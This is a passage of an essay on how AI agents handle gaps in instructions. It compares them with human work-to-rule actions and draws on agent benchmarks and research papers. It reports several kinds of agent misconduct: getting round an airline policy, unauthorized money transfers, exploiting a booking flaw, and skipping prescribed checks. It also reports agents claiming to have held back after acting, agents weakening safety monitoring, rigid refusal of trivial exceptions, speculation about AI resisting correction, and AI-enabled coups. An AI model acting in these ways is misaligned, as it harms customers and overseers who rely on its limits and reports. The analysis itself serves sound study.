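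Scores on the banking test have since doubled, but the leading models still fail about half the tasks. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5.

Results on general office work are similar. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ran agents on 657 workflows in areas such as finance, sales and personnel, each with limits on what the agent was allowed to do. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a limit in 41.6 per cent of the workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3 per cent.

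### The letter of a policy against its purpose

In a well-documented case from the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed the letter of a policy while defeating its apparent purpose. The policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the model found two ways round it. It could cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. It could also upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin, whose tickets allowed changes, then change the flight. The model could move the passenger back down afterwards.

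Anthropic thought the model did this out of empathy for customers in trouble, such as one who had to rebook after a death in the family. The model read its instructions literally to help the customer, not to cause delay as British train drivers had with the engine rule. The graders expected a refusal and marked these runs as failures.

Whether the upgrade defeated the policy is debatable. Airlines sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that they can charge more for flexible ones. A passenger who pays for an upgrade and keeps it has bought a flexible ticket, which the airline presumably wants to sell. Downgrading the passenger afterward is harder to defend if the airline refunds the difference, because the passenger then gets the flexibility for free.

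Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy clearly ruled out every route to a change, including indirect ones. This gap was therefore easy to close once somebody noticed it. Stating the purpose had not helped British Rail, because its drivers wanted the trains to run late.

Models can also refuse exceptions that most people would make. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared how people and the language models of early 2025 decided whether to make an exception to a policy. The models nearly always refused, even when a purchase exceeded a price limit by one cent. People refused less often as the breach got smaller.

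The models may still have understood what a rule was for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments with rules such as an apartment owner's ban on shoes, introduced to keep the floor clean. People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it, and earlier studies had found that models' judgments correlated very highly with people's. But a model's judgments can correlate highly with people's and still be much more rigid. If people would allow exceptions 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time in three kinds of case, and a model would allow them 1, 5 and 9 per cent of the time, the correlation is perfect, yet the model refuses nearly every exception.

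*Judge AI* (2026) suggests that language models are rigid in legal decisions because they learn from the official account of how judges decide, which stresses rules, rather than from what judges actually do. Railway staff, by contrast, learned their shortcuts from colleagues. But the paper limits its conclusion to models without further training on chosen examples or human feedback, and developers give nearly all commercial models such training.

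Some tests penalize AI agents for being flexible. The grading rules in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) count it as a violation if a customer-service agent makes an unauthorized exception in response to an emotional appeal. Companies have good reason to want such a rule, because customers can lie about a bereavement. But a high score shows only that the agent held firm, not whether it could recognize the rare case in which a good manager would have made an exception.

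The same instructions can also produce different behaviour when a company changes models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned developers that existing prompts might need rewriting because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than earlier models, which had inferred more of what the writer meant. Suppose a shop had told its agent to offer every unhappy customer a discount, and the old model sensibly skipped customers who had already received one. A more literal model would offer them another. The instruction had worked only because the old model did not follow it exactly, much as some railway timetables worked only because staff skipped certain rules. The guide does not show how often such problems occurred.

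### Asking, guessing and stopping

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask someone, guess or stop. Which is best depends on the stakes. If a guess has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong action costs *W* and a question costs *Q*, the agent should ask when

*pW* > *Q*

Suppose an agent's question costs $2 of someone's time and one in five of its guesses is wrong. The agent should guess when drafting an email that would cost $5 to redo, because guessing costs $1 on average. It should ask before cancelling a flight if a wrong cancellation would cost $400, because guessing then costs $80 on average. Stopping without asking saves the $2 but leaves the work undone, which makes little sense if someone is available to answer.

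In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically removed information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and writing a sales report. They wrote seven versions of each task. One was complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the restrictions on what the agent might do were either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) and four harnesses, and published the resulting 20,160 runs in October 2026.

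| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

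The zero in the last row overstates how badly the agents behaved, because the graders applied restrictions that nobody had told them about. A new employee in the same position might well have broken those restrictions too. The figure does show how much compliance depended on written restrictions. Agents complied almost every time when they were given the restrictions, but seldom avoided the forbidden actions through caution alone.

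The ambiguous restrictions are a fairer test of judgment because the agent had some information about what was intended. In one scheduling task, the instructions banned clearly secret material but described tools for opening protected profiles as resources for the job. A careful employee would probably have asked before using the tools. Across all tasks with ambiguous restrictions, agents followed the intended restrictions in fewer than half of the runs.

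Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so an agent that asked and waited usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the instructions lacked the goal, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when they lacked the restrictions.

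Those gains also give a rough idea of how often the agents asked questions. An agent with complete instructions succeeds about 76.5 per cent of the time, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in about 4 per cent of runs (3.2 ÷ 76.5). The same calculation gives at least 30 per cent where the goal was missing. Agents seem to ask much more readily when they don't know what to produce than when they don't know what is forbidden, which is understandable because only a missing goal stops the work.

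Agents given vague context processed 69 per cent more text than those given complete instructions, probably because they searched through possible sources. They still succeeded in only 27.8 per cent of runs.

The two GPT-5.6 models succeeded most often with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models, on average, when something was unclear or missing. The average ranking stayed the same in estimates that supplied answers to the models' questions, so unanswered questions do not explain the result. A company that chose an agent by testing it on well-written instructions could easily pick the wrong one.

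In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to hold back. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. An agent could pass the changed task by refusing or asking. In results published in July 2026, 17 models handled 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1 per cent of the changed ones.

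Gemini 3.1 Pro got both halves of a pair right most often, at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 per cent. Gemini was much better at acting than at holding back, while Opus 4.7 was the only model that was slightly better at holding back. The average across all the models was 45.7 per cent. It would have been about 48 per cent (0.806 × 0.591) if success on one half of a pair were unrelated to success on the other, so being able to do a task evidently did not help an agent notice when it shouldn't do it.

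On the altered tasks, agents held back and said so in 59.9 per cent of runs. In 17.8 per cent they stopped without properly explaining why, which does no harm but leaves the user to find out that the work is not done. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead, and in 2.6 per cent they took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

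The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of the altered tasks that required an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report. An agent that considered the harm from a wrong action, *W*, would have held back more often before acting than before reporting.

Models also vary greatly in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks with information missing, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43 per cent of the way through its work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50 per cent of the way through. By then, an agent may already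 have done something it cannot undo.

Asking in every session would not have been ideal either, because the tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), a test in which some of the missing details don't affect the result. *LHAW* therefore also measures how much each question improves an agent's performance.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained models with a method that rewards a question according to how much more likely the correct answer becomes after the user replies, and separately rewards asking only when the query is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (October 2026) reported that an agent trained to clarify asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. It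 decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Developers therefore seem able to teach a model when to ask, at least for the kinds of gaps they train on.

### Four gaps in an organization's rules

Li and Zhao argued in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (August 2026) that many failures blamed on an agent's lack of common sense come from what the organization left out of its rules. An agent receives the procedure, while experienced staff also know the exceptions, which facts to check and what has gone wrong before. Their main example is a complaint-handling rule that tells the agent to empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution. When one customer keeps asking for the amount of a refund, the agent keeps expressing sympathy, and the customer gets angrier.

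The rule has what Li and Zhao call a boundary gap, because it tells the agent what to do but not when doing so will backfire. Even with the exception added, the agent would know only that some customers want sympathy and others want a figure, not which this customer wants. Li and Zhao call this missing fact a runtime-value gap.

Many companies tell AI agents to pass "complex cases" to a human without defining complexity, which leaves it unclear who must find out what the customer needs. A more useful instruction would be to hand over the conversation when the agent cannot tell. A company also fails to learn from a complaint about too much empathy if it merely adds a rule against it. The agent's mistake was to misjudge what the customer wanted, and under the new rule it may make the opposite mistake with the next customer.

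Li and Zhao propose that organizations record, next to each rule, a real case in which it failed and the question that would have revealed the problem. They have not tested whether this helps. Their paper contains only hypotheses and a design for an experiment comparing ordinary rules with rules expanded in this way. The AM-Bench results fit the diagnosis, since agents seldom followed unwritten restrictions, but those results do not show that recording past failures is the best remedy.

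A company that collects exceptions will also want to know when it has enough. Li and Zhao give a formula for this. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new kind of exception, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most about

ln(1/δ) ÷ *T*

If a company handles 300 complaints without finding a case its rules do not cover, it can be 95 per cent confident that such cases make up no more than 1 per cent of complaints (ln 20 ≈ 3, and 3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). At 10,000 complaints a month, that could still mean about 100 such cases. The estimate also assumes that the kinds of complaints do not change and that staff report every failure. Li and Zhao warn that staff may keep quiet if the record can be traced to them, and a company could then wrongly conclude that its rules are complete.

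### Filling gaps in contracts

Language models can be very good at working out what a missing contract clause contained. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one negotiated clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that depended on it and asked people and language models to choose among four outcomes. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The 465 members of the public averaged 55 per cent, the 48 lawyers and judges 59 per cent and the six language models 88 per cent. The models' scores ranged from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

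In one contract dispute, a rapper and a booking agency disagreed over whether the agency kept its commission when an injury forced the rapper to cancel a show. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless it had been grossly negligent. Only 32 per cent of the public chose the right outcome, while the leading models chose it more than 90 per cent of the time.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about what contracts usually contain, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. When the researchers gave the models only the contract's title, accuracy still averaged 68 per cent. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, it fell to 60 per cent.

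A larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts gave a similar average accuracy, 87 per cent. The models were right about 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual rule and about 60 per cent when it didn't. These two figures are approximate because another model classified the clauses as usual or unusual. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each of those the parties had reversed the usual rule.

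A company whose rules resemble everyone else's can expect an agent to guess them well. A company that deliberately does something unusual, such as accepting returns after a year when its competitors allow a month, should write it down, because the agent will otherwise probably apply the competitors' rule. If the company uses one model throughout, the agent will probably make the same mistake in every branch. Human staff would make more varied mistakes, so a manager would be more likely to notice that branches disagreed.

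The contract results look far better than those from AM-Bench, where agents never succeeded without the written restrictions. One reason is that Arbel and Hoffman told the models that a clause was missing and where, while the agents in AM-Bench had to notice the gap themselves while working on a task. The hidden clauses had also once been part of the contracts, so other clauses might refer to them. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a gap the parties never thought about may leave fewer clues.

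### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, and both want models to look beyond the wording of an instruction. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a business that uses Claude has not foreseen a situation, Claude should consider what the business would most plausibly want. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction, but not to overstep, for example by deciding on their own to email people outside the conversation.

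Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they try to prevent overstepping. Anthropic relies mainly on the agent's judgment. During long tasks, it wants Claude to avoid wasting time waiting by finding ways to ask people questions and by making choices that are easy to reverse, but to pause before an action that could be destructive. OpenAI puts more weight on an agreed scope, which covers the side effects an agent may cause and the points at which it must stop for approval. This gives the principal, the person or body giving the instructions, more certainty about what the agent will do, but the principal has to define the scope in advance and may leave gaps in it.

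### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent that tries to infer the purpose of an instruction may take actions that nobody authorized. In the banking test, Sierra found that many models carried out the right actions and then added others that seemed helpful. For example, an agent asked to replace a bank card might also file a fraud dispute. The customer may welcome this, or may have to explain to the bank that there was no fraud.

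In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying transfers was missing, then made unauthorized transfers of $500 anyway. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reported in August 2026 on a test by the security company Aikido. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a flaw in a mock gym's booking system to get past a booking limit in nine of ten runs. Aikido tested only one agent on one invented application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and thought more reasoning would probably have produced more refusals. When Anthropic released the model in February, it warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first.

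ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed similar cases outside tests, in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

An AI agent can read one instruction too literally and another too freely in the same task. When Claude Opus 4.5 cancelled and rebooked a flight, it read the airline's policy very literally and the customer's request very generously. An instruction to be less literal might have led it to consider what the airline wanted and refuse, or might have encouraged it to help the customer in even more inventive ways. The agent also needed to know whether the airline's purpose or the customer's came first.

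A company can limit the damage without settling how an agent should read its instructions. TechRepublic recommends giving agents access only to what they need and requiring a person's approval for consequential actions. A booking system that checks the limit itself will reject an extra booking however the agent interprets the rule. Such checks work for limits a programmer can state exactly, such as a number of bookings or a sum of money, but not for deciding whether an angry customer wants sympathy or a refund.

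## How far the lesson carries over from human staff to AI staff

An organization that replaces its staff with AI agents may still depend on unwritten judgment, because instructions to agents are incomplete, as instructions to people are. Agents fill the gaps according to dispositions they acquired in training, so what the organization produces depends partly on those dispositions, much as a railway depends on how its drivers read the rule book. These gaps can cause harm. But the comparison with human staff is limited, because AI agents cannot withhold everything that people can, and they change their behaviour for different reasons.

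### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. They argued that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers cannot think of every situation, covering all those they do think of costs too much, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a score. Errors in rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable.

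In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A person working on the same terms would walk round it, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things. Someone who ignored that term might have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel guilty. A rule against breaking vases would not fully solve the robot's problem. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the patients held it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would have to learn to predict what a community would condemn in each situation.

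Language models have since learned a great deal about what people condemn, and one that controlled the robot would probably avoid the vase. But people still leave things out of their instructions. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction omitted something the task turned out to need. By examining the project, an agent could have worked out about half of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest had to come from the user.

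*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of contracts. It proposes governing agents through legally enforceable contracts, "removing any dependence on AI agent benevolence or preference". Enforcement can give whoever runs an agent a reason to make it keep its promises, but it helps less when the contract has no term for the situation or when, as with Hart and Moore's wedding cake, no court could check whether the term had been met.

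Agents may also leave more gaps in contracts than necessary. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents left out contingencies they could have put into words, and broke contracts when that was convenient, without the kind of grievance that leads human staff to work to rule. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that when agents make contracts, courts may look for the parties' intentions in the instructions that people gave the agents, but those instructions will also have gaps.

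### An agent that works to rule

Liu, Liu and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of following instructions literally. They built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The first instruction covered at most two of the five, but an agent could discover the others from the project's code and records. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries payments. The logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so an agent that adds the module without accounting for this will charge customers twice.

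The researchers told some agents to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing beyond it, and others to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The table gives the average first-attempt results of eight leading models for these two versions and for a third in which the instructions were actually complete.

| Instructions | Requirements met | Tasks with all five met |
|---|---:|---:|
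| Incomplete, read literally | 36.3% | 6.7% |
| Incomplete, agent free to infer the rest | 57.4% | 15.4% |
| Complete | 91.6% | 74.0% |

The literal version is close to a work-to-rule with no overtime ban and no wish to cause delay. Judgment added about 21 percentage points, and complete instructions added another 34. The tasks exaggerate both effects, because the researchers deliberately removed most of the requirements from the instructions. On these tasks, though, the agents' judgment fell well short of making up for incomplete instructions.

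### What AI agents can withhold

AI agents work no voluntary overtime, so an organization cannot lose it. A company that wants more work from its agents pays for more computing. The hypothetical depot described earlier lost 50 repairs a day when all its staff worked to rule, and the 15 of those that came from lost overtime would not occur with AI agents. Losses from obstructive readings of the rules should also be small as long as the agents have no reason to want delay.

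Railwaymen learned tolerated shortcuts from colleagues, but an AI agent starts with the written procedure. A company that replaces experienced staff with AI agents may therefore lose those shortcuts on the first day, and the effect could resemble a work-to-rule.

Agents also find their own shortcuts. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four models through business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and checking the identity of corporate customers. In the identity checks, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the prescribed checks. A manager who saw only the correct answer would not know that the agent had taken a shortcut, and so could not be said to have tolerated it.

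Schabert and Peters then used software to release each procedure one step at a time, so that an agent could not skip ahead. Across all the procedures, the share of runs in which an agent answered correctly without doing the required work fell from between 2.1 and 4.5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The change lowered the accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The smallest model became more reliable, because it had often lost track of its place in the full procedure.

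This resembles a work-to-rule imposed by the employer, and it did not come close to stopping the work. But the researchers had already corrected faults in the procedures, and the losses were much larger where the right path depended on what came later. In video classification, the share of answers that were both correct and backed by the required work fell by 21.6 percentage points. Agents confined to one step at a time also could not compensate for mistakes in the procedure. In one customer-service procedure, the step for deciding whether to escalate a case came before the step for checking whether the agent had resolved it, and the agents followed that order until somebody changed it.

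### Longer rulebooks

Few postmen can have known the thousands of pages of regulations that governed them in 1962. An AI agent can search that many pages for every parcel, so an organization can give it far more written rules. Making the rules more precise also helps. When Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures to specify exact tools, thresholds and exceptions, one model's success rate rose from 61 to 83 per cent.

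Adding rules also creates more chances for them to conflict with each other. The 240 regulations in the British Railways rule book form 28,680 pairs (240 × 239 ÷ 2), and nobody is likely to have checked every pair. A longer rulebook also can't cover situations its writers did not foresee.

Even rare gaps matter in long tasks. If a share *q* of steps falls outside the rules and the agent stops at each one, it finishes a task of *n* steps unaided with probability

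(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table applies this to hypothetical 50-step tasks. The last column assumes that a person answers each question and the agent then continues.

| Steps outside the rules | Tasks finished unaided | Questions per 1,000 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 36% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 50 |

A company could move from the first row to the second by writing rules for three-quarters of the gaps. It could also finish 78 per cent of tasks correctly by using an agent that never stops and fills three-quarters of the gaps correctly. With better rules, the other 22 per cent of tasks stop and wait for a person, whereas the agent that guesses completes them with at least one mistake that may go unnoticed.

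The formula assumes that gaps in the rules fall at random. If they cluster in a few unusual tasks, the agent finishes more tasks unaided. For example, if the rules still missed 2 per cent of steps, but all of those steps were in one-tenth of the tasks, the agent would finish at least 90 per cent of tasks unaided. An employer therefore needs to know where the gaps fall as well as how many there are.

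### Who answers the questions

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped where they were or pulled over, and some blocked intersections until the company suspended the service (Fortune, 2025). The software's rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes also sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

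The same thing could happen to an office full of agents that stop to ask for confirmation, although Waymo's cars are not language-model agents with a staff manual. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was small and had not adapted them as the fleet grew. The rule had become outdated, rather like the Austrian limit on registered letters, which inflation had made absurd.

The number of people needed to answer questions depends on whether the questions arrive together. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask one question during an eight-hour day, an average of 125 an hour, and the staff can answer 150 an hour. Normally the agents wait very little. If one event makes them all ask within the same few minutes, the last agent waits nearly seven hours for an answer.

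Agents that have stopped can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that it would be dangerous for driverless cars to lose contact with the people supporting them.

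During disputes with human staff, managers could do some of the work themselves or find others who knew how. An organization that has relied on AI agents for years may have few such people left. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would leave fewer substitutes even before the agents arrive.

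An employer can replace an AI agent much faster than it can replace a technician with years of job-specific knowledge. If the agent's knowledge of the job is in files, another company's model can read them the same day. The new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the employer would need to test it before an emergency.

### Copies that change together

Participation in a work-to-rule was usually uneven, and its extent was often disputed. If every agent in an organization runs on the same model, an update that makes the model follow instructions more literally affects all of them at once. A manager facing a union knows when the action began and what might end it. An update can come without an announcement or a demand, so the manager may see only a gradual rise in complaints.

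If a company updates the AI model in every branch at once, it also has no comparison group, the same problem that made the New York police slowdown so hard to study. It can avoid this by updating half its branches first and comparing them with the rest for a few weeks. If the updated branches do worse, it can go back to the old model, provided the supplier still offers it.

Updates can spread improvements just as quickly, and faster than any railway could retrain all its drivers. After the power cut, Waymo announced a change that would give its whole fleet more information about outages, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

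Copies of one model do not always behave alike. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a working day in simulated organizations, with another language model playing their coworkers. In one task, the agent ran a television station's schedule and had to move a programme. It needed the sales manager's written agreement before offering the advertiser a new slot. In three attempts, Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, waited for approval once and made the offer too early twice.

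Over 100 tasks, the same agent passed 68.2 per cent of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have passed about 32 per cent of tasks on all three attempts and 97 per cent at least once. It actually passed 50 per cent on all three and 84 per cent at least once. A company that used this model in every branch would therefore see some mistakes in all of them and others only occasionally.

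### Retraining instead of bargaining

An employer who wants people to work differently has to persuade, pay or replace them, whereas whoever controls an AI model can retrain it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought a sufficiently strategic AI system might resist a change to its original reward, so people would in effect have to buy it out, as they pay a contractor to accept new terms. They called this speculative and suggested that a system uncertain about its goal might welcome correction.

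Most employers can rewrite an AI model's instructions or change supplier, but retraining the model is usually up to a developer with many other customers.

The developer also has to be able to tell what the training achieved. The agents tested by Barres and colleagues passed an average of 92.8 per cent of checks on technical work but only 61.3 per cent of checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. Fifty-four professionals did the same jobs, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. Letting agents reason for longer cut their failures to act by 30 per cent but their failures to hold back by only 10 per cent.

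An employer would also be unwise to assume that the most capable agent is the most discreet. Models' scores on a broad index of capability correlated at 0.87 with performance on most of the checks, but at only 0.30 with keeping confidences. The second figure is very uncertain because the study covered only eleven models. AI supervisors may not notice the agents' failures either. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade the agents' work without a list of what to check, four missed more than half of the failures.

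Training can make judgment worse if it rewards only what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from economics in which teachers paid according to test results spend less time on creative problem-solving. A developer who rewards an agent for closing complaints quickly may similarly teach it to neglect customers who need more time.

### Staff who can refuse

Dependence on staff, treated so far as a weakness, can also protect the public from the people in charge. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states serve their citizens partly because they need people at every level. Officials apply the law with discretion, and police and soldiers can question or refuse orders. A government that recruits its forces from a population it badly mistreats risks losing the support of those forces. AI agents could remove this restraint, and leaders may want them for that reason.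 Properly controlled agents would not take bribes, build up power of their own or challenge an order out of conviction.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar argument about coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has normally needed many people's cooperation, but AI could let a small group seize power without it.

The opposing case is that staff can also obstruct leaders with a legitimate mandate. New York's police slowed down partly in anger at an elected mayor, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary said that striking over questions that belonged to Parliament was a challenge to democracy. Refusal is also unreliable, since soldiers and officials have carried out terrible orders throughout history. An AI agent that refuses orders on its own judgment may judge badly, and the public has no vote on how its developer trained it.

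In Simon's model of employment, an employee accepts any order within a set *X* and refuses those outside it. Each human employee has a somewhat different *X*, which no employer fully controls, but the developer of an AI model largely determines *X* for every copy.

If an unlawful order needs 100 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the officials are replaced by 100 copies of one model that has the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, and the copies all decide alike, the chance is 95 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so their figure would be higher than 0.6 per cent, and a single refusal may not stop the order. But officials with different consciences still provide some protection that copies lack.

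Developers could train models to refuse such orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend for coups. If the training worked, it might be more dependable than human conscience, because every copy of a model would refuse. But it might work less well in an organization of agents than in a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with simulated consultancies and software teams. The simulated organizations met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well. Agents working on a small part of a problem overlooked the wider rules, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

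Human staff can both fill gaps in their instructions and refuse orders, but these are separate abilities. A government could buy AI agents that are excellent at working out what it wants and never refuse to do it. Such agents would be very unlikely to work to rule, but using them would also remove a restraint on the government that human staff provide without anyone having to design it.

### The missing experiment

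No published experiment seems to have compared AI-staffed organizations with and without the freedom to fill gaps in their rules. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) examined agents' freedom to choose their roles, which is different from the freedom to decide what to do in situations the rules don't cover. It ran 25,000 tasks with teams of up to 256 agents. Teams that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14 per cent better than centrally coordinated teams and 44 per cent better than fully autonomous ones.

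AI-run businesses already exist, so a test is feasible. Fortune (2026) reported on a vending machine that an AI agent had run at Anthropic's office for about a year. A co-founder of Andon Labs, which installed it, doubted that people could do much better. But Anthropic says it made several changes to improve the business, including changing the agent's tools and adding an AI chief executive, so it is hard to tell what any one change contributed. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) is a better model for an experiment because it compares flat and hierarchical teams with the same five roles, prompts, tools, models and data.

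A suitable organization would be a simulated insurer whose agents register, assess and pay claims and answer customers. Every version would receive the same 1,000 claims, including some that the rulebook does not settle. People who had not seen the rulebook would write a few of the claims, so that some gaps are unforeseen.

| Version | Rulebook | What agents do at a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Ordinary | Decide in the light of the insurer's goals |
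| Literal | Ordinary | Stop and ask a person |
| Obstructive | Ordinary | Choose the reading that causes most delay |
| Complete | Covers every planned gap | Decide in the light of the insurer's goals |

The difference between the free and literal versions would measure what judgment contributes. The obstructive version would show how much further a hostile reading of the rules reduces performance, an effect that no human dispute has isolated. The complete version would show how much better rules could reduce the dependence on judgment. Researchers should count wrong payments as well as finished claims, because free agents might finish more claims by guessing. They could also vary the share of literal agents and the number of people answering questions, to see when a queue forms.

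Claims in the same queue delay one another, so each run of the whole insurer would count as one observation. If the share of claims settled correctly had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, the researchers would need about 44 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

They would also have to check that agents told to follow instructions literally did so. In the tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the incomplete instructions covered about 14 per cent of the requirements, yet agents told to infer nothing met 36 per cent. The projects may already have met some of the requirements that the instructions left out, or the agents may have kept using judgment despite being told not to.
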